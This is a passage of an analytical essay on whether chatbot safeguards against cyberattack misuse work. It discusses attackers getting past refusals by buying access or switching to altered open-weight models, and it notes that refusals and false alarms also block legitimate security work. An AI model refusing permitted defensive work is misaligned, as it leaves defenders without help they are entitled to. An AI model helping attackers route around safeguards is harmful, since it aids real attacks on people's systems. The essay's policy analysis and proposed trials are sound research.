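Supporters can argue that safeguards don't have to be perfect to be useful. Many novices give up when a chatbot refuses, and others lose time or attract attention. Hughes and colleagues found signs on the criminal forums that safeguards had some effect. Attackers also steal or buy access to the leading models, which suggests that those models offer something freely available ones don't.

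Critics can reply that a security team that follows the rules has to accept a refusal or apply for verification, while a criminal can buy access or download an altered model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers increasingly appeared to be using several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again found that they might use different ones at different stages of their work. Britain's NCSC also mentions cheap open models and resold access among the reasons attacks have become cheaper. But people also use several models because each is good at something different, so attackers' use of several doesn't prove that refusals drove them to it.

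The disagreement is largely about how many people get help elsewhere after being refused. Suppose safeguards turn away 60 of every 100 novices who want help with an attack. If 45 of those 60 get equally good help elsewhere, the safeguards stop 15 people. If only 15 do, the safeguards stop 45, even though they are no better at recognising attackers.

Whether safeguards work probably depends on the task. For a script like the one of 3 June, the critics are mostly right, because almost any model can write it and free tools do the same job. Safeguards help more against attacks that need the strongest models, especially when an agent works through a provider's systems for hours. That advantage will shrink if downloadable models catch up. OpenAI wrote in February that many models would soon have strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones.

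Even temporary protection may help if defenders use the time it gives them. In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. But the same safeguards slow down some of the people repairing their systems, so it is important to know how much they hinder that work.

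The companies' reports can't settle whether their safeguards work, because they mainly describe the misuse that each company found on its own service. The companies also have an interest in presenting their safeguards as effective and their models as powerful. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, warns about autonomous attacks and also promotes a defence product that uses Gemini.

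A randomised trial could provide better evidence. Researchers would have novices attack a practice network using one of three models: a commercial model with its usual safeguards, the same model without them, or an altered open-weight model. The results would support the case for safeguards only if the group using the unrestricted commercial model clearly did better than both other groups. If the group with safeguards did just as well, the safeguards would be of little use, and if the open-weight group did, attackers could avoid the safeguards by switching to such a model. A parallel trial could give security professionals ordinary defensive tasks and measure how much work they lost to refusals and false alarms, with and without verified access.

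AI companies could also publish what share of legitimate security requests their systems block, how long attackers remain active before a ban, and how many return after one. To find out how many move to a competitor, companies would have to compare records with each other. Anthropic already shares information about attackers with other companies, but as long as nobody tracks banned users across services, it can't tell from its data whether a user gave up or switched to another model.
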